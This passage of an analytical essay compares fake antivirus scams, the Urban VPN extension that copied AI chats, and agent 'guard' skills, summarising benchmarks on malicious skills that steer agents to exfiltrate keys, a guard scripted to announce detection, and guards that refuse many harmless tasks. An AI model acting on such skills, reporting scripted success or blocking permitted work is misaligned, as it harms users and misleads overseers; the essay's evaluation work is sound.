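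### What shrank the trade

The trade in fake antivirus software fell sharply in the middle of 2011. Krebs on Security's *Huge Decline in Fake AV Following Credit Card Processing Shakeup* (2011) reported that the number of customers of the antivirus company McAfee dealing with fake antivirus had dropped by more than 60% since late May. The trade magazine CIO reported that McAfee's competitor Kaspersky Lab counted 50,000 to 60,000 attacks a day in June and fewer than 10,000 later in the year. Alfred Huger, a reader of Krebs's site, pointed out that such counts include only the fakes that antivirus products already recognise. Still, both companies saw a large fall, and several of the fraudulent businesses closed at about the same time.

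Police action is one explanation. In June, authorities in the United States and seven European countries seized more than 40 computers from a gang that had infected over 960,000 machines and taken about $72 million, according to eWeek's *Fake Antivirus Declines After June Raids Shut Down Credit Card Payments*. On 23 June, Russian police arrested Pavel Vrublevsky, co-founder of the payment company ChronoPay, and accused him of hiring a hacker to attack a competitor. But someone involved in the search of ChronoPay's offices told Krebs on Security that its employees had also been running customer support for fake antivirus programs.

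The second explanation, that the sellers could no longer collect card payments, is hard to separate from the arrest. On 2 July, BestAV, one of the larger networks, told its promoters that it couldn't pay them in full because large sums were stuck in banks or processing. Other networks reported similar trouble or disappeared.

Search engines may also have helped. Bogdan Botezatu, a researcher at Bitdefender, told CIO that better filtering had kept the fraudsters' pages out of the top results. This is plausible because fake antivirus had relied heavily on search. Of the malicious domains Google's team found through suddenly popular search terms, 61% were fake antivirus domains.

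The FTC's case probably did less. A court halted the Innovative Marketing operation after the agency brought charges in 2008, yet the number of new fake antivirus domains kept rising through 2009. The judgment of more than $163 million against the last defendant, Kristy Ross, came in October 2012, after the trade had shrunk. The case stopped one large seller, but others could replace it.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, explain why payments were a better target than websites. A fraudster could replace a blocked web domain within minutes for a few dollars. By January 2010, Google was blocking fake antivirus domains so quickly that the median one lasted less than an hour, but the sellers registered more. Losing a bank was far more serious, because arranging a new one could take weeks and the old bank might keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it had held back to cover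 disputed payments.

To find the banks, McCoy and colleagues placed hundreds of orders with 40 networks selling pharmaceuticals or pirated software. A successful purchase shows which bank receives the money. The owner of a copied brand can then complain to a card network such as Visa, which can fine the bank if it keeps serving the seller. Accounts named in complaints usually fell out of use within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a network after one of its accounts fell out of use.

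| Next attempt to buy | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Succeeded through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks, which took time and money but didn't often stop them. The effect was greater for pirated software, where one manufacturer pursued every seller and each new account the seller opened. No further purchase succeeded after 6 of 16 of these complaints, compared with 8 of 44 cases without a complaint. The numbers are small, but sellers also announced on private forums that their networks had closed.

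This research is not evidence that card companies defeated fake antivirus, though it is often cited that way. McCoy and colleagues left fake antivirus out of the analysis because they had too little data on it, and the complaints they tracked began in November 2011, months after the trade had collapsed. The method also relied on complaints from brand owners, and two software networks kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that had complained. A fake antivirus program with an invented name may not infringe anyone's brand, though the card networks' rules also forbid any illegal sale.

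Even so, the loss of card processing seems to best explain why the fall was so sudden, since several separate businesses failed within weeks and complained of the same problem. None of the researchers or companies who tried to explain the decline suggested that buyers had become better at spotting fakes.

Cutting off card payments may also work less well against a fake guard. Stefan Savage, a co-author of *Priceless*, said in a comment on Krebs on Security (2012) that most American customers won't use unfamiliar payment methods, so sellers who can't take cards typically lose about 90% of their sales. He said ransomware was an exception because its victims are frightened enough to try a new method. A free guard that makes money from stolen data doesn't charge its users, so card networks have no payments to block.

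### The same scan in 2024

False scans continued after the businesses that made them famous had closed. In March 2024, two Cyprus-based companies, Restoro and Reimage, agreed to pay $26 million to settle FTC charges (FTC, 2024). According to the agency, the companies used fake Windows pop-ups to warn people that their computers were infected and urge them to run a scan, which typically reported serious problems regardless of the computer's condition. The software to fix them cost $27 to $58.

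Buyers then had to phone the company to activate the software. Salespeople connected to the buyer's computer, presented routine errors as signs of malware, and said the new software couldn't fix them without a technician, who cost hundreds of dollars more. SecurityWeek's *Tech Support Firms Agree to $26M FTC Settlement Over Fake Services* reports that they showed buyers the Windows Event Viewer, a log that records minor errors even on healthy computers, and used the scanning service VirusTotal to show them problems found on other people's machines.

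FTC investigators exposed the scheme by buying the software for a computer that had no faults and already had antivirus protection. If a scan reports serious problems on a computer known to be healthy, the scan must be wrong. Ordinary buyers can't run this test because they don't know whether their computers are healthy and hope to use the scan to find out.

In March 2025 the FTC began sending 736,375 refunds worth more than $25.5 million, or about $35 each. People accepted about $13.1 million through PayPal, and the FTC later sent cheques to the rest. The refunds came about a year after the settlement, and many victims needed an agency to collect the evidence for them.

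### What people notice about warnings

Experiments help explain why copied warnings work. In *Failure to Recognize Fake Internet Popup Warning Messages* (2008), David Sharek, Cameron Swofford and Michael Wogalter interrupted 42 students at a computer with pop-up boxes. One was modelled on a genuine Windows message. The others contained clues that they came from a web page, such as a cursor that turned into a hand. More than half of the students clicked "OK" on the fakes, about as often as on the genuine message. Many said they only wanted to get rid of the box, so the clicks reflect inattention as well as belief. The students also had little at stake on a laboratory computer.

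People pay more attention to a warning that fills the browser window. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured responses to more than 25 million real browser warnings. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. This tendency to obey prominent warnings protects people when the warning is real, but it also helps a fraudster who can copy its appearance.

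These studies tested how people respond to a message on a screen, not how they choose a product. Research on VPNs is closer to how people would choose a guard. A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a user's internet traffic through its provider's computers. This hides the traffic from the local network but could let the provider observe it, so buyers have to trust the provider with the traffic they want to protect.

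Reethika Ramesh, Anjali Vyas and Roya Ensafi (2023) surveyed 1,252 American VPN users and interviewed nine VPN providers for *"All of Them Claim to Be the Best"*. Many users relied on and trusted VPN review websites, but the providers said that money mostly drove those sites' recommendations. Users also had mistaken ideas about what a VPN protects them from and what data it collects. The survey suggests that users would seek help from unreliable sources, though it didn't ask them to tell a good VPN from a bad one. They already used VPNs, so inexperience doesn't fully explain their mistakes.

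### Urban VPN

In December 2025, the security company Koi reported on Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension that combined a VPN with something close to an AI guard. It had more than 6 million users, an average rating of 4.7 stars from 58,000 reviews, and a "Featured" badge from Google. Google says its staff review every extension before awarding the badge.

The extension's Chrome store page advertised "AI protection". This feature checked what users typed into AI chatbots for personal data, such as an email address, and checked the chatbots' replies for suspicious links. It displayed a warning if it found either. Someone who typed a telephone number into ChatGPT might see the warning and conclude that the extension was protecting their privacy.

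Koi found that the extension was also copying the whole conversation. It had a separate script for each of ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, and inserted that script into the page when the user opened the site. The script replaced the two standard browser functions that web pages use to send and receive data, so every request and reply passed through the extension's code first. The script extracted the user's messages, the chatbot's answers, timestamps and conversation identifiers. Another part of the extension compressed this data and sent it to Urban VPN's servers.

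The copying continued whether or not the VPN was connected or the AI warnings were turned on. Users could stop it only by removing the extension. It had begun on 9 July 2025 with version 5.5.0, which browsers installed automatically, so many people had chosen the product before the copying began.

Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the publisher in the Chrome and Microsoft Edge stores. One of the products was called Urban Browser Guard. The eight listings had just over 8 million users between them, and all but one carried a "Featured" badge.

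The publisher disclosed some of this. A consent screen during installation listed "ChatAI communication" among the data the extension processed and gave protection as the reason. The privacy policy said more directly that the company would collect the prompts and outputs of AI chats, and that "we also disclose the AI prompts for marketing analytics purposes". It also said that the company shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated firm that Koi describes as a data broker, and that BiScience used the data commercially and shared the results with business partners. But on the Chrome store page, where people decided whether to install the extension, the developer declared that it did not sell user data to third parties outside approved uses. People who had installed the extension before July never saw the new consent screen.

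A very careful buyer could therefore have found the truth by reading the whole privacy policy and believing it over the store page. This gives some support to those who favour disclosure, but it also shows that disclosure achieves little if the accurate version is in the document that the fewest people read. The short label in the store was misleading, unlike the labels that Erlei and colleagues tested.

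Koi sells a service that detects such extensions, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the case. Its main claims are still fairly strong, because it named the version, scripts and servers, which other researchers could check, and quoted the company's own policy on what happened to the data. Its criticism of Google is less certain. Koi takes the badge to mean that Google's reviewers either missed the copying or didn't object to it, but they may have examined a version from before July. Google's rules forbid passing user data to data brokers, and the extension was still in the store, with its badge, when Koi published.

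The fake antivirus scan detected nothing, whereas the Urban VPN extension's warnings may have worked as advertised. A user could have tested them by typing in a made-up email address and seen the warning appear, but the test would not have shown where the conversation was being sent.

### MoltGuard and the scripted success

The built-in test for MoltGuard, an OpenClaw guard made by OpenGuardrails, may not show whether the guard works. OpenGuardrails says the product protects users from prompt injection, data theft and malicious commands. In April 2026, an automated check by the security company Mondoo reported that the skill's text instructs the agent to read a sample email containing a hidden attack, then give the user a prewritten message: "MoltGuard detected it! Your security protection is now active."

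Mondoo calls this a false report that gives a misleading impression of protection, but the words it quotes don't prove that. MoltGuard's plugin may examine the sample email and find the attack, in which case the message is true even though someone wrote it in advance. Plenty of legitimate software has a prepared message for a successful test. The message would be misleading if the agent also gave it when the test failed. Mondoo quotes no instruction for a failed test, but it also doesn't report running the test with the detector switched off.

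That experiment would be simple. According to MoltGuard's text, a remote service called Core performs all the detection, so someone could block the connection to Core and run the setup again. If the agent still announced that MoltGuard had detected the attack, the message would be worthless as evidence. If it reported a failure, Mondoo's accusation would be wrong.

Mondoo also objects that MoltGuard sends data to a remote service, runs commands and can display the user's access key. These are reasons for caution, but broad access alone doesn't show that a guard is fake. Mondoo, which sells tools for managing the risks of skills, also suggests that MoltGuard could serve as a Trojan horse (a harmful program disguised as a useful one), but this is speculation. The evidence here justifies criticising the way MoltGuard demonstrates itself, but not calling it a fraud.

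The criticism matters because of how evidence works. By Bayes' rule, a message should change a user's mind according to how much likelier it is if the guard works than if it doesn't:

odds after the message = odds before × (chance of the message if the guard works ÷ chance if it doesn't)

A scripted message could look identical on the screen to one that reports a real detection. The scripted message appears whether or not the detector is running, so seeing it should leave the user no more confident than before. Suppose instead that the agent reports only what the detector finds, and that a working detector catches the sample 99% of the time while a broken one raises an alarm 1% of the time. An alarm is then 99 times as likely if the detector works, so a user who began with even odds should now be 99% sure that it is running.

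Antivirus software has long had a test that users can run themselves. The EICAR test file is a harmless 68-character string that antivirus companies have agreed to treat as a virus. A user can save the file and see whether the antivirus program reacts. If nothing happens, the program is probably switched off or broken. The file comes from outside the product, so the seller doesn't control when or how the user runs the test.

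A similar test for guards could use a harmless hidden instruction, such as one telling the agent to create an empty file with a particular name. It would work better with several documents, with the user tossing a coin for each one to decide whether to include the instruction. A guard that always claims to have blocked an attack would fail at the first clean document. A guard that guessed at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten documents right. The user would also need the guard's own record of what it had blocked, to rule out refusals by the model itself.

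A fake could pass such a test with a few lines of code that recognise a famous test file and nothing else, and a guard that catches the standard instruction may miss one that an attacker words differently. The test also wouldn't have revealed the copying to Urban VPN's users. But it would at least expose a guard that does nothing, which a scripted message can't do.

### Which cues failed

Few of the usual cues in these cases were signals in Shostack's sense, because dishonest sellers could send them too. Fraudsters could copy the look of Windows for the price of some web design, make a scan report problems at no cost, and cheaply refund the few buyers who asked.

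Urban VPN's rating was harder to imitate because it came from tens of thousands of reviews, but reviewers could judge only what they could see, such as whether the VPN connected. Many of them had also installed it before it began copying AI chats. If Google awarded the badge before that update, its approval didn't cover the copying either. The consent screen presented the collection of AI chats as part of the protection, which would mislead someone who read it quickly.

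Vyacheslav Zakorzhevsky of Kaspersky told people never to pay for a security product that arrives unannounced. This rule did work against fake antivirus, because almost all false scans appeared that way. It is easy to remember and needs no technical knowledge, but it would not have helped with Urban VPN, which people chose themselves from a store. They would probably find a guard for their agent the same way.

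The people who exposed these products used methods that ordinary buyers rarely have. The FTC bought software for a computer it knew to be healthy, and Koi examined the extension's code and network traffic. On the evidence so far, most buyers can avoid the crudest fakes by ignoring unsolicited warnings, but they can't reliably recognise a fake that looks professional and comes from a store. This evidence is indirect because none of the user studies involved agents or guards.

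### An experiment on agent users

An experiment could test this directly with people who use agents but don't program, and a group of developers for comparison. Each participant would receive an agent with an invented mailbox and files, so no real data would be at risk, and would choose a guard for it from an imitation store.

The store would offer three kinds of guard. The first would block attacks and keep the data on the machine. The second would do nothing except announce a successful test, and the third would block attacks but copy the files to the researchers' server. The researchers would vary the ratings, badges and privacy labels at random, so that each appeared equally often beside good and bad guards. Some participants would see a scripted demonstration and others would run a real test. Everyone would choose once from the store page and again after two weeks of use, because some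 faults might not show up at first.

The researchers should measure the difference between how often people install real guards and how often they install fakes. If participants install 80% of the real guards and 75% of the fakes, the difference is only 5 percentage points, so they can hardly tell the two apart, even though the 80% looks impressive by itself. The difference would be zero for someone who installs every guard or none.

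The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose each person chooses once between an honest guard and a fake, so that guessing is right 50% of the time. If people's true success rate were 60%, a study of about 200 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from guessing, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. To find out whether a real test raises success from 60% to 70%, the researchers would need about 360 people in each group.

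Participants who know that half the guards are fake will be more suspicious than shoppers in a real store, so the researchers should tell some participants only that they are trying out a new service. They should also run the experiment twice, and between rounds pay someone to redesign the fakes around whatever cues people had relied on. A cue that helps in the first round but fails in the second would be of little use in a real market, where sellers of fakes also adapt.

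If people chose honest guards from the store page in both rounds, buyers could do much of the judging themselves. If they succeeded only after running a real test, stores and harness makers would have a reason to build in such a test. The guard that protects while it steals would be the hardest to detect. If even two weeks of use didn't help people avoid it, someone other than the buyer would have to check where a guard sends its data.

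## Do honest guards protect in use, and could a user notice?

An honest maker may still not know how many attacks its guard stops on a customer's machine, because a laboratory can reproduce only some of customers' tasks, settings and habits. The evidence on agent guards comes from simulated tasks, while the best evidence from people's own computers is about antivirus software.

### Antivirus on fifty laptops

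In the winter of 2011 to 2012, researchers in Montreal tested a Trend Micro antivirus product much as doctors test a drug (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013, *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections*). They sold 50 people identical laptops at a discount, with the product already installed, and asked them to use the machines as they normally would. Participants came in once a month for four months to answer a questionnaire while a researcher ran diagnostic tools to find anything the antivirus had missed. Their payments for attending covered the price of the laptop.

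The product detected 95 different threats on 19 machines, so 38% of participants encountered at least one. The researchers also found 20 suspected threats that it had missed. They first dismissed two of these as clean, but *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) counted all 20. Twelve were unwanted programs such as browser toolbars, seven were adware and one was a fake antivirus program.

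The product therefore caught 95 of 115 threats in people's homes, or 83%. Leaving out the unwanted programs raises the figure to 92%. Two laboratories that tested Trend Micro's protection in the same period reported 98% and 99%.

The size of that gap is uncertain. If each threat counts as an independent trial, the 83% could be anything from about 75% to 88%, and the true uncertainty is larger because one participant accounted for 28 of the 95 detections. The laboratories may also have defined a threat differently. It is also unclear which product was tested, since the 2013 paper names Trend Micro's premium home package and the 2018 paper names its business product, OfficeScan. The diagnostic tools may have missed threats that the antivirus also missed, in which case 83% is too high. Trend Micro helped pay for the study, but that is unlikely to explain a result that made its product look worse.

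The trial had no group without antivirus, so it couldn't measure how many infections the product prevented. ITBusiness.ca reported that unprotected users were 5.5 times more likely to be infected in a study by Microsoft, which makes antivirus software. Part of that difference probably has other causes, because people who go without antivirus may also neglect updates or download riskier files. Still, the product in the trial blocked 95 threats on 50 laptops, so it very likely prevented some harm.

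In a later and much larger study, Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues compared antivirus products using data that Microsoft's security tools collected from customers' machines. The rankings changed with users' age, gender and socio-economic status. Rankings of guards may also depend on the user, so the best guard for a programmer may not be the best for an accountant.

### What the participants noticed

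Participants reported only one of the 20 missed threats without being asked: the fake antivirus program, which showed constant warnings and closed every other program except the web browser. When the researchers asked about the missed threats, participants mentioned something strange in eight replies, such as a new home page or redirected searches, and said in seven that nothing unusual had happened. Most of the missed programs were adware and toolbars, which change what people see on the screen. Software that quietly copied files would have given them less to notice.

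Participants' opinions of the product were an equally poor guide. Their average monthly rating of its protection stayed between 7.5 and 7.8 out of 10. The ten people whose antivirus had missed something gave it 7.1 on average, compared with 7.8 for the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with such a small group the study might have overlooked a real one.

Each month, between 60% and 72% of participants said an alert comforted them because it showed the antivirus was working. The researchers had set the product to stay quiet, and about a third of participants wanted more interaction with it. A vendor could therefore please customers by showing more alerts, even if the product stopped no more attacks.

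### Installed guards and always-loaded guards

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, July 2026) reports the first of two recent experiments on guards written as skills. The researchers collected 175,891 English-language skills from two public marketplaces, then used a scanner followed by language models to identify 1,799 that seemed to hide risky behaviour behind an ordinary purpose. From these they chose 263 for testing, after human experts had checked each one.

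Of the 263 skills, 139 were plainly malicious. For example, one claimed to set up monitoring software but told the agent to read the user's login keys and send them away. The other 124 were risky only in some circumstances. One turned a company's internal notes into a guide by sending them to an outside service, which would be fine if the user had agreed.

The researchers paired each skill with a harmless request and ran the agent in a sandbox with fake passwords and services. Another AI model then read the record of the run and counted an unsafe action whenever the agent attempted the harmful step, even if the sandbox stopped it.

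Liu and colleagues tested thirteen models in three harnesses, though not in every combination. They measured the unsafe-execution rate, which is the share of risky cases in which the agent carried out the harmful action. Without a guard, this rate ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI. Even the agents without a guard had a little protection, because every agent had received a general instruction to put the user's goals ahead of the skill's.

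The researchers then wrote a guard skill and tested it with four of the models. In one version, they installed the guard and let the agent decide whether to open it. In the other, they loaded it before the agent used the risky skill. They also measured over-defence, the share of 40 harmless skills that the agent blocked or refused to use.

| Model | Unsafe, no guard | Unsafe, guard installed | Unsafe, guard always loaded | Over-defence, installed | Over-defence, always loaded |
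|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 39.16% | 34.98% | 28.14% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.73% | 42.97% | 22.43% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.53% | 16.35% | 7.22% | 5% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.32% | 29.66% | 14.45% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Average | 33.94% | 30.99% | 18.06% | 1.88% | 22.50% |

Installing the guard alone did little. The agent opened the guard only if it already suspected a skill, but the guard was supposed to alert it to suspicious skills. With Gemini 3 Flash, unsafe runs fell from 115 to 113. The researchers ran each case once, so a difference that small could easily disappear if they ran the cases again. Still, all four models improved slightly, which suggests that the effect is real but weak.

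Loading the guard every time cut unsafe actions by between 28% and 65%. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved most, but it also refused or blocked 24 of the 40 harmless skills. It used 43% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on harmless tasks because it often stopped early. Some of its improvement may therefore come from refusing or abandoning tasks. Gemini 3 Flash is better evidence that the guard works, because its unsafe actions fell by half and it blocked only two harmless skills.

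The test favored the guard because the researchers wrote the guard from the benchmark's own list of risks. Someone selling a guard doesn't know in advance which attacks customers will face. The experiment also left out the models that had done best without a guard, such as Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't directly measure what a guard would add to them.

A user would have missed most of the failures. When these four models acted unsafely without a guard, they gave no warning in 78% to 93% of cases. The agent often completed the requested task too, so the user would have received a finished document with no sign that anything else had happened.

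### SkillSonar and the need to be consulted

SkillSonar, the guard that Yang and colleagues built as an editable skill, asks the agent to sort each sensitive action into one of four levels:

- **R0:** routine actions that the task clearly needs, which go ahead.
- **R1:** probably harmless actions, such as editing one requested file, which go ahead once the agent has narrowed them or stated their scope.
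- **R2:** actions with a real risk, such as sending data out. The agent must justify them, reduce them where it can, and ask the user if they affect sensitive data, lasting settings or outside accounts.
- **R3:** actions clearly outside the task, such as secretly copying passwords. The agent must drop them and look for a safer way to finish the job.

Yang and colleagues improved the guard's text by automated trial and error, using 95 malicious cases. A program tested one version, gave its failures to a language model, which revised the text, then tested the revised versions and kept the most promising. The final tests used 52 new cases of the same risk types and 59 cases of two new types (exceeding permissions and mishandling private data).

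The table gives the results in Claude Code. The task score measures how much of the user's original request the agent completed despite the malicious skill.

| Model | Risk types | Unsafe, no guard | Unsafe, SkillSonar | Task score, no guard | Task score, SkillSonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Familiar | 48.2% | 10.4% | 81.1% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | Unseen | 60.6% | 11.5% | 83.9% | 71.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Familiar | 48.1% | 9.6% | 76.4% | 73.0% |
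| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Unseen | 70.7% | 25.4% | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Familiar | 58.8% | 1.9% | 73.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Unseen | 55.9% | 3.4% | 76.6% | 52.8% |

The guard worked on unfamiliar risks too, so it had learned more than a list of known attacks. GPT-5.4 became the safest of the three models but finished much less of the work.

These results depend on an instruction, placed before every task, that tells the agent to call SkillSonar before doing anything else. Without it, GLM-5 acted unsafely in 40.0% of familiar cases and 58.2% of unseen ones, not much better than with no guard. Someone who installs the skill from a store and does nothing more should expect roughly that result. Putting the same rules permanently into the agent's general instructions helped only partly, and GLM-5 still acted unsafely in 35.3% of familiar cases and 43.7% of unseen ones. Yang and colleagues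 attribute the difference to the skill format.

Other tests were harder. When an automated attacker had three rounds to adapt to the finished guard, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 45.1% without the guard. On SkillSafetyBench, a benchmark from another team, SkillSonar reduced the attack success rate from 93.3% to 52.9%.

SkillSonar seemed to interfere little with harmless work. GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about the same on harmless tasks with and without it, while GPT-5.4's score fell from 79.3% to 72.4%. But these tasks involved no third-party skill, so there was little for the guard to flag. The 40 harmless skills in OpenSkillRisk were a more demanding test, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did badly on them with a different guard. Yang and colleagues also answered every request for confirmation with a standard reply, so their task scores don't include the time a user would spend answering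 them.

### How other protections compare

Claude Code's own permission controls did about as well as SkillSonar at stopping attacks on GLM-5. With the AcceptEdits preset, which in this experiment asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, the unsafe rate was 12.2% for familiar risks and 7.3% for unseen ones. Agents completed less of the familiar work than with SkillSonar, and about as much of the unseen work. This supports the view that people should rely on the harness, but only if they keep its controls strict. When the researchers let common commands, including any Python program, run without confirmation, the rates went back up to 46.0% and 61.0%.

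Yang and colleagues also tested two guards that check each action from outside the model. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules through Claude Code's hooks, reduced unsafe actions from 47.7% to 29.4% on familiar risks but left them at 57.6% on unseen ones. With TS-Guard, which uses a separate model to judge each call, the rates were 41.2% and 49.2%, respectively. Both guards interfered with harmless work more than SkillSonar did.

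This reverses the ranking in *ClawKeeper*, where Liu and colleagues, a different team from OpenSkillRisk's, rated plugins safer than skills. Both findings can be right. A plugin can enforce a rule that the model would ignore, but this helps little if nobody wrote the right rule. Yang and colleagues had also developed SkillSonar on examples from the same dataset, and they ran the two rival guards only once.

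Neither experiment tested HOL Guard, AI Guardian or AgentGuard. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) is more relevant to products on the market because it compares prompt-injection detectors, the models that some guards use to scan what an agent reads. These include models from the security company Protect AI and from Meta. The detectors' false-alarm rates on harmless results from an agent's tools ranged from 0% to more than 90%.

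Protect AI's detector looked accurate on ordinary text, where it wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. But it flagged 30.1% of harmless tool results in one set of agent tasks and 66.9% in another. A message confirming a password was a typical trigger. In the first set, these false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of tasks, because an agent reads several results during one task. For example, if an agent reads three results and each has a 30% chance of a false alarm, the task has only a 34% chance of avoiding one.

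Detectors that did badly on one set of agent tasks usually did badly on the other, so buyers would learn something useful from a test on realistic tool results, but not from a score on emails or web pages. A low false-alarm rate doesn't prove that a detector offers protection, since one that never raised an alarm would score 0%.

### A thousand uses of a skill

Most skills that people use are presumably harmless, which changes how a guard's results look in daily use. Suppose 1% of skill uses are risky. Liu and colleagues flagged about that share of marketplace skills in OpenSkillRisk, although people don't choose skills at random. Of 1,000 uses, 10 would then be risky and 990 harmless.

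Without a guard, Claude Haiku 4.5 would carry out about 2.1 of the 10 risky actions (20.53%). With the guard always loaded, it would carry out about 0.7 (7.22%). The guard would prevent about 1.3 unsafe actions but, at Haiku's over-defence rate of 60%, would interfere with 594 harmless uses. Using the average rate for the four models would give 223, but the rates vary considerably between models.

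| Model, guard always loaded | Unsafe actions prevented per 1,000 uses | Harmless uses blocked per 1,000 uses | Harmless uses blocked for each unsafe action prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 1.1 | 74 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.1 | 50 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3 | 594 | 446 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.8 | 173 | 97 |

If a needless block costs the user 50 cents' worth of time, the guard pays for itself when the average unsafe action would cost more than about $12 with Gemini 3 Flash, or about $223 with Claude Haiku 4.5. A stolen password could cost far more than either amount, but many unsafe actions would cost nothing.

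The share of risky skills matters just as much. If 1 use in 1,000 is risky, the guard blocks about 4,500 harmless uses of Claude Haiku 4.5 for each unsafe action it prevents, compared with about 41 if 1 in 10 is risky. A guard that checks every action therefore makes more sense for someone who tries unknown skills every day than for someone who uses the same five skills for a year.

With only 40 harmless skills in the test, Claude Haiku 4.5's true over-defence rate could be from about 45% to 74%. The unsafe-execution rates are uncertain too, because they depend on which AI model judges the cases. When the researchers had other models re-judge the context-dependent cases for four agents, the rate for GLM 5.1 fell from 33.1% to 25.8% with one judge and 21.8% with another.

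### How long one user would have to watch

A careful user might try to find out whether the guard works by using the agent with it for a while and without it for a while, then counting the unsafe actions. Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of uses, *n*, needed in each period:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the chance of an unsafe action per use without the guard, and *p*₂ is the chance with it. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

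For Claude Haiku 4.5, if 1 in 100 skill uses is risky, *p*₁ is 0.00205 and *p*₂ is 0.00072. The formula gives about 12,000 uses with the guard and as many without it, and the user would expect about 9 unsafe actions with the guard and 25 without. At 20 skill uses a day, the comparison would take more than three years, and the model, the guard and the attacks would all change in that time.

This assumes that the user notices every unsafe action. If half go unnoticed, as with the missed threats in the antivirus trial, each period needs about 25,000 uses. For a guard that the user has merely installed, the difference is so small that each period would need about 165,000 uses even if the user noticed every unsafe action.

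Users notice interference much sooner. If a guard blocks 60% of harmless uses, its owner will probably notice within hours, and may end up preferring a guard that does nothing, since it would never interrupt.

### A field trial of guards

Many users together could produce the evidence that one user can't. Lalonde-Lévesque, Davis and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Anti-Virus Products with Field Studies*, sketched a comparison of four antivirus products with 50 people using each. A year later they recommended at least 200 people per product for at least four months. A trial of guards could follow the same plan but assign people at random to one of four groups:

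1. The harness's own protections alone.
2. The same protections and a real guard, which participants install themselves and leave on its normal settings.
3. The same protections and the same guard, set up by the researchers to check every action.
4. The same protections and a sham guard, which looks real but never stops an attack.

All participants would keep the protection already built into the harness. They should include people who don't program, because the best guard may differ between types of user. The researchers would record every tool call, and reviewers would check the records for unsafe actions without knowing which group each record came from.

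Some people take more risks than others, so researchers learn less from 1,000 uses by one person than from one use each by 1,000 people. In the Montreal trial, the antivirus found nothing on 31 of the 50 laptops. Suppose each participant makes 1,000 skill uses in four months and each person's results have a correlation of 0.01 with one another, a modest figure chosen for illustration. The number of uses needed then rises from the 12,000 in the earlier calculation to about 135,000, or 135 people per group. A trial with 200 people per group could detect the benefit of an always-loaded guard like the one in OpenSkillRisk. It would probably miss the benefit of a guard that is merely installed, which would take about 1,800 people per group to detect.

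Planted attacks would make the trial more sensitive. With participants' consent, the researchers could occasionally plant a risky skill that targets fake passwords, so they would know when each guard had faced an attack. If the OpenSkillRisk rates held, about 100 planted attacks per group would be enough to detect the effect of the always-loaded guard, and about 1,350 the effect of the installed one. With 200 people in each group, each person would face at most seven. But planted attacks test a guard only against attacks the researchers thought of, so the researchers should report them separately from attacks participants encountered on their own.

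The cost would be moderate. Lalonde-Lévesque and colleagues estimated that a remote trial with 200 people would cost $46,000, including $20,000 to develop the software. At the same rates, a trial with 800 people would cost about $124,000, not counting the considerable work of reviewing what their agents did.

The trial should also count how much harmless work each guard blocks and how many people have switched it off after four months, since even an effective guard protects few people if most remove it within a week. The trial would show that honest guards protect people in everyday use if the group with the always-loaded guard had clearly fewer unsafe actions than the group with the harness alone, even counting the people who turned the guard off.

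The sham guard would show whether users can tell a real guard from a fake one. At the end, everyone in the third and fourth groups would guess whether their guard had been real. The sham would have to interrupt harmless work about as often as the real one, or people would recognise it by the lack of interruptions. If participants guessed right only about half the time, customers' satisfaction with a guard would be no evidence that it works.

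## Does a guard create more risk than it removes?

A field trial could show how many attacks a guard stops, but would probably miss the rare harms the guard itself causes. A few hundred people observed for four months are unlikely to include anyone whose guard delivers malware in an update. Most evidence on these harms comes from incidents and from researchers who looked for faults. Even a genuine guard can do harm through flaws in its code, a release that an attacker has tampered with, or the data it collects.

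### Flaws in antivirus software

Antivirus software has to examine files that may be malicious. It unpacks archives and decodes documents, often with more access to the computer than the user has. A bug in the code that does this can give an attacker control of the machine, even if the user never opens the file.

Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero found such mistakes in products from several companies, including Sophos, Kaspersky, Trend Micro and Symantec. In June 2016 he disclosed several flaws in the scanning engine that Symantec's business products shared with its Norton products for home users. The products were vulnerable in their default settings, and an email could trigger the flaws without any action by the recipient. Norton therefore exposed its users to a new attack through email attachments, a threat that people had bought it partly to prevent. On Windows, some of the faulty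 code ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Symantec had also used open-source components that it hadn't updated for at least seven years.

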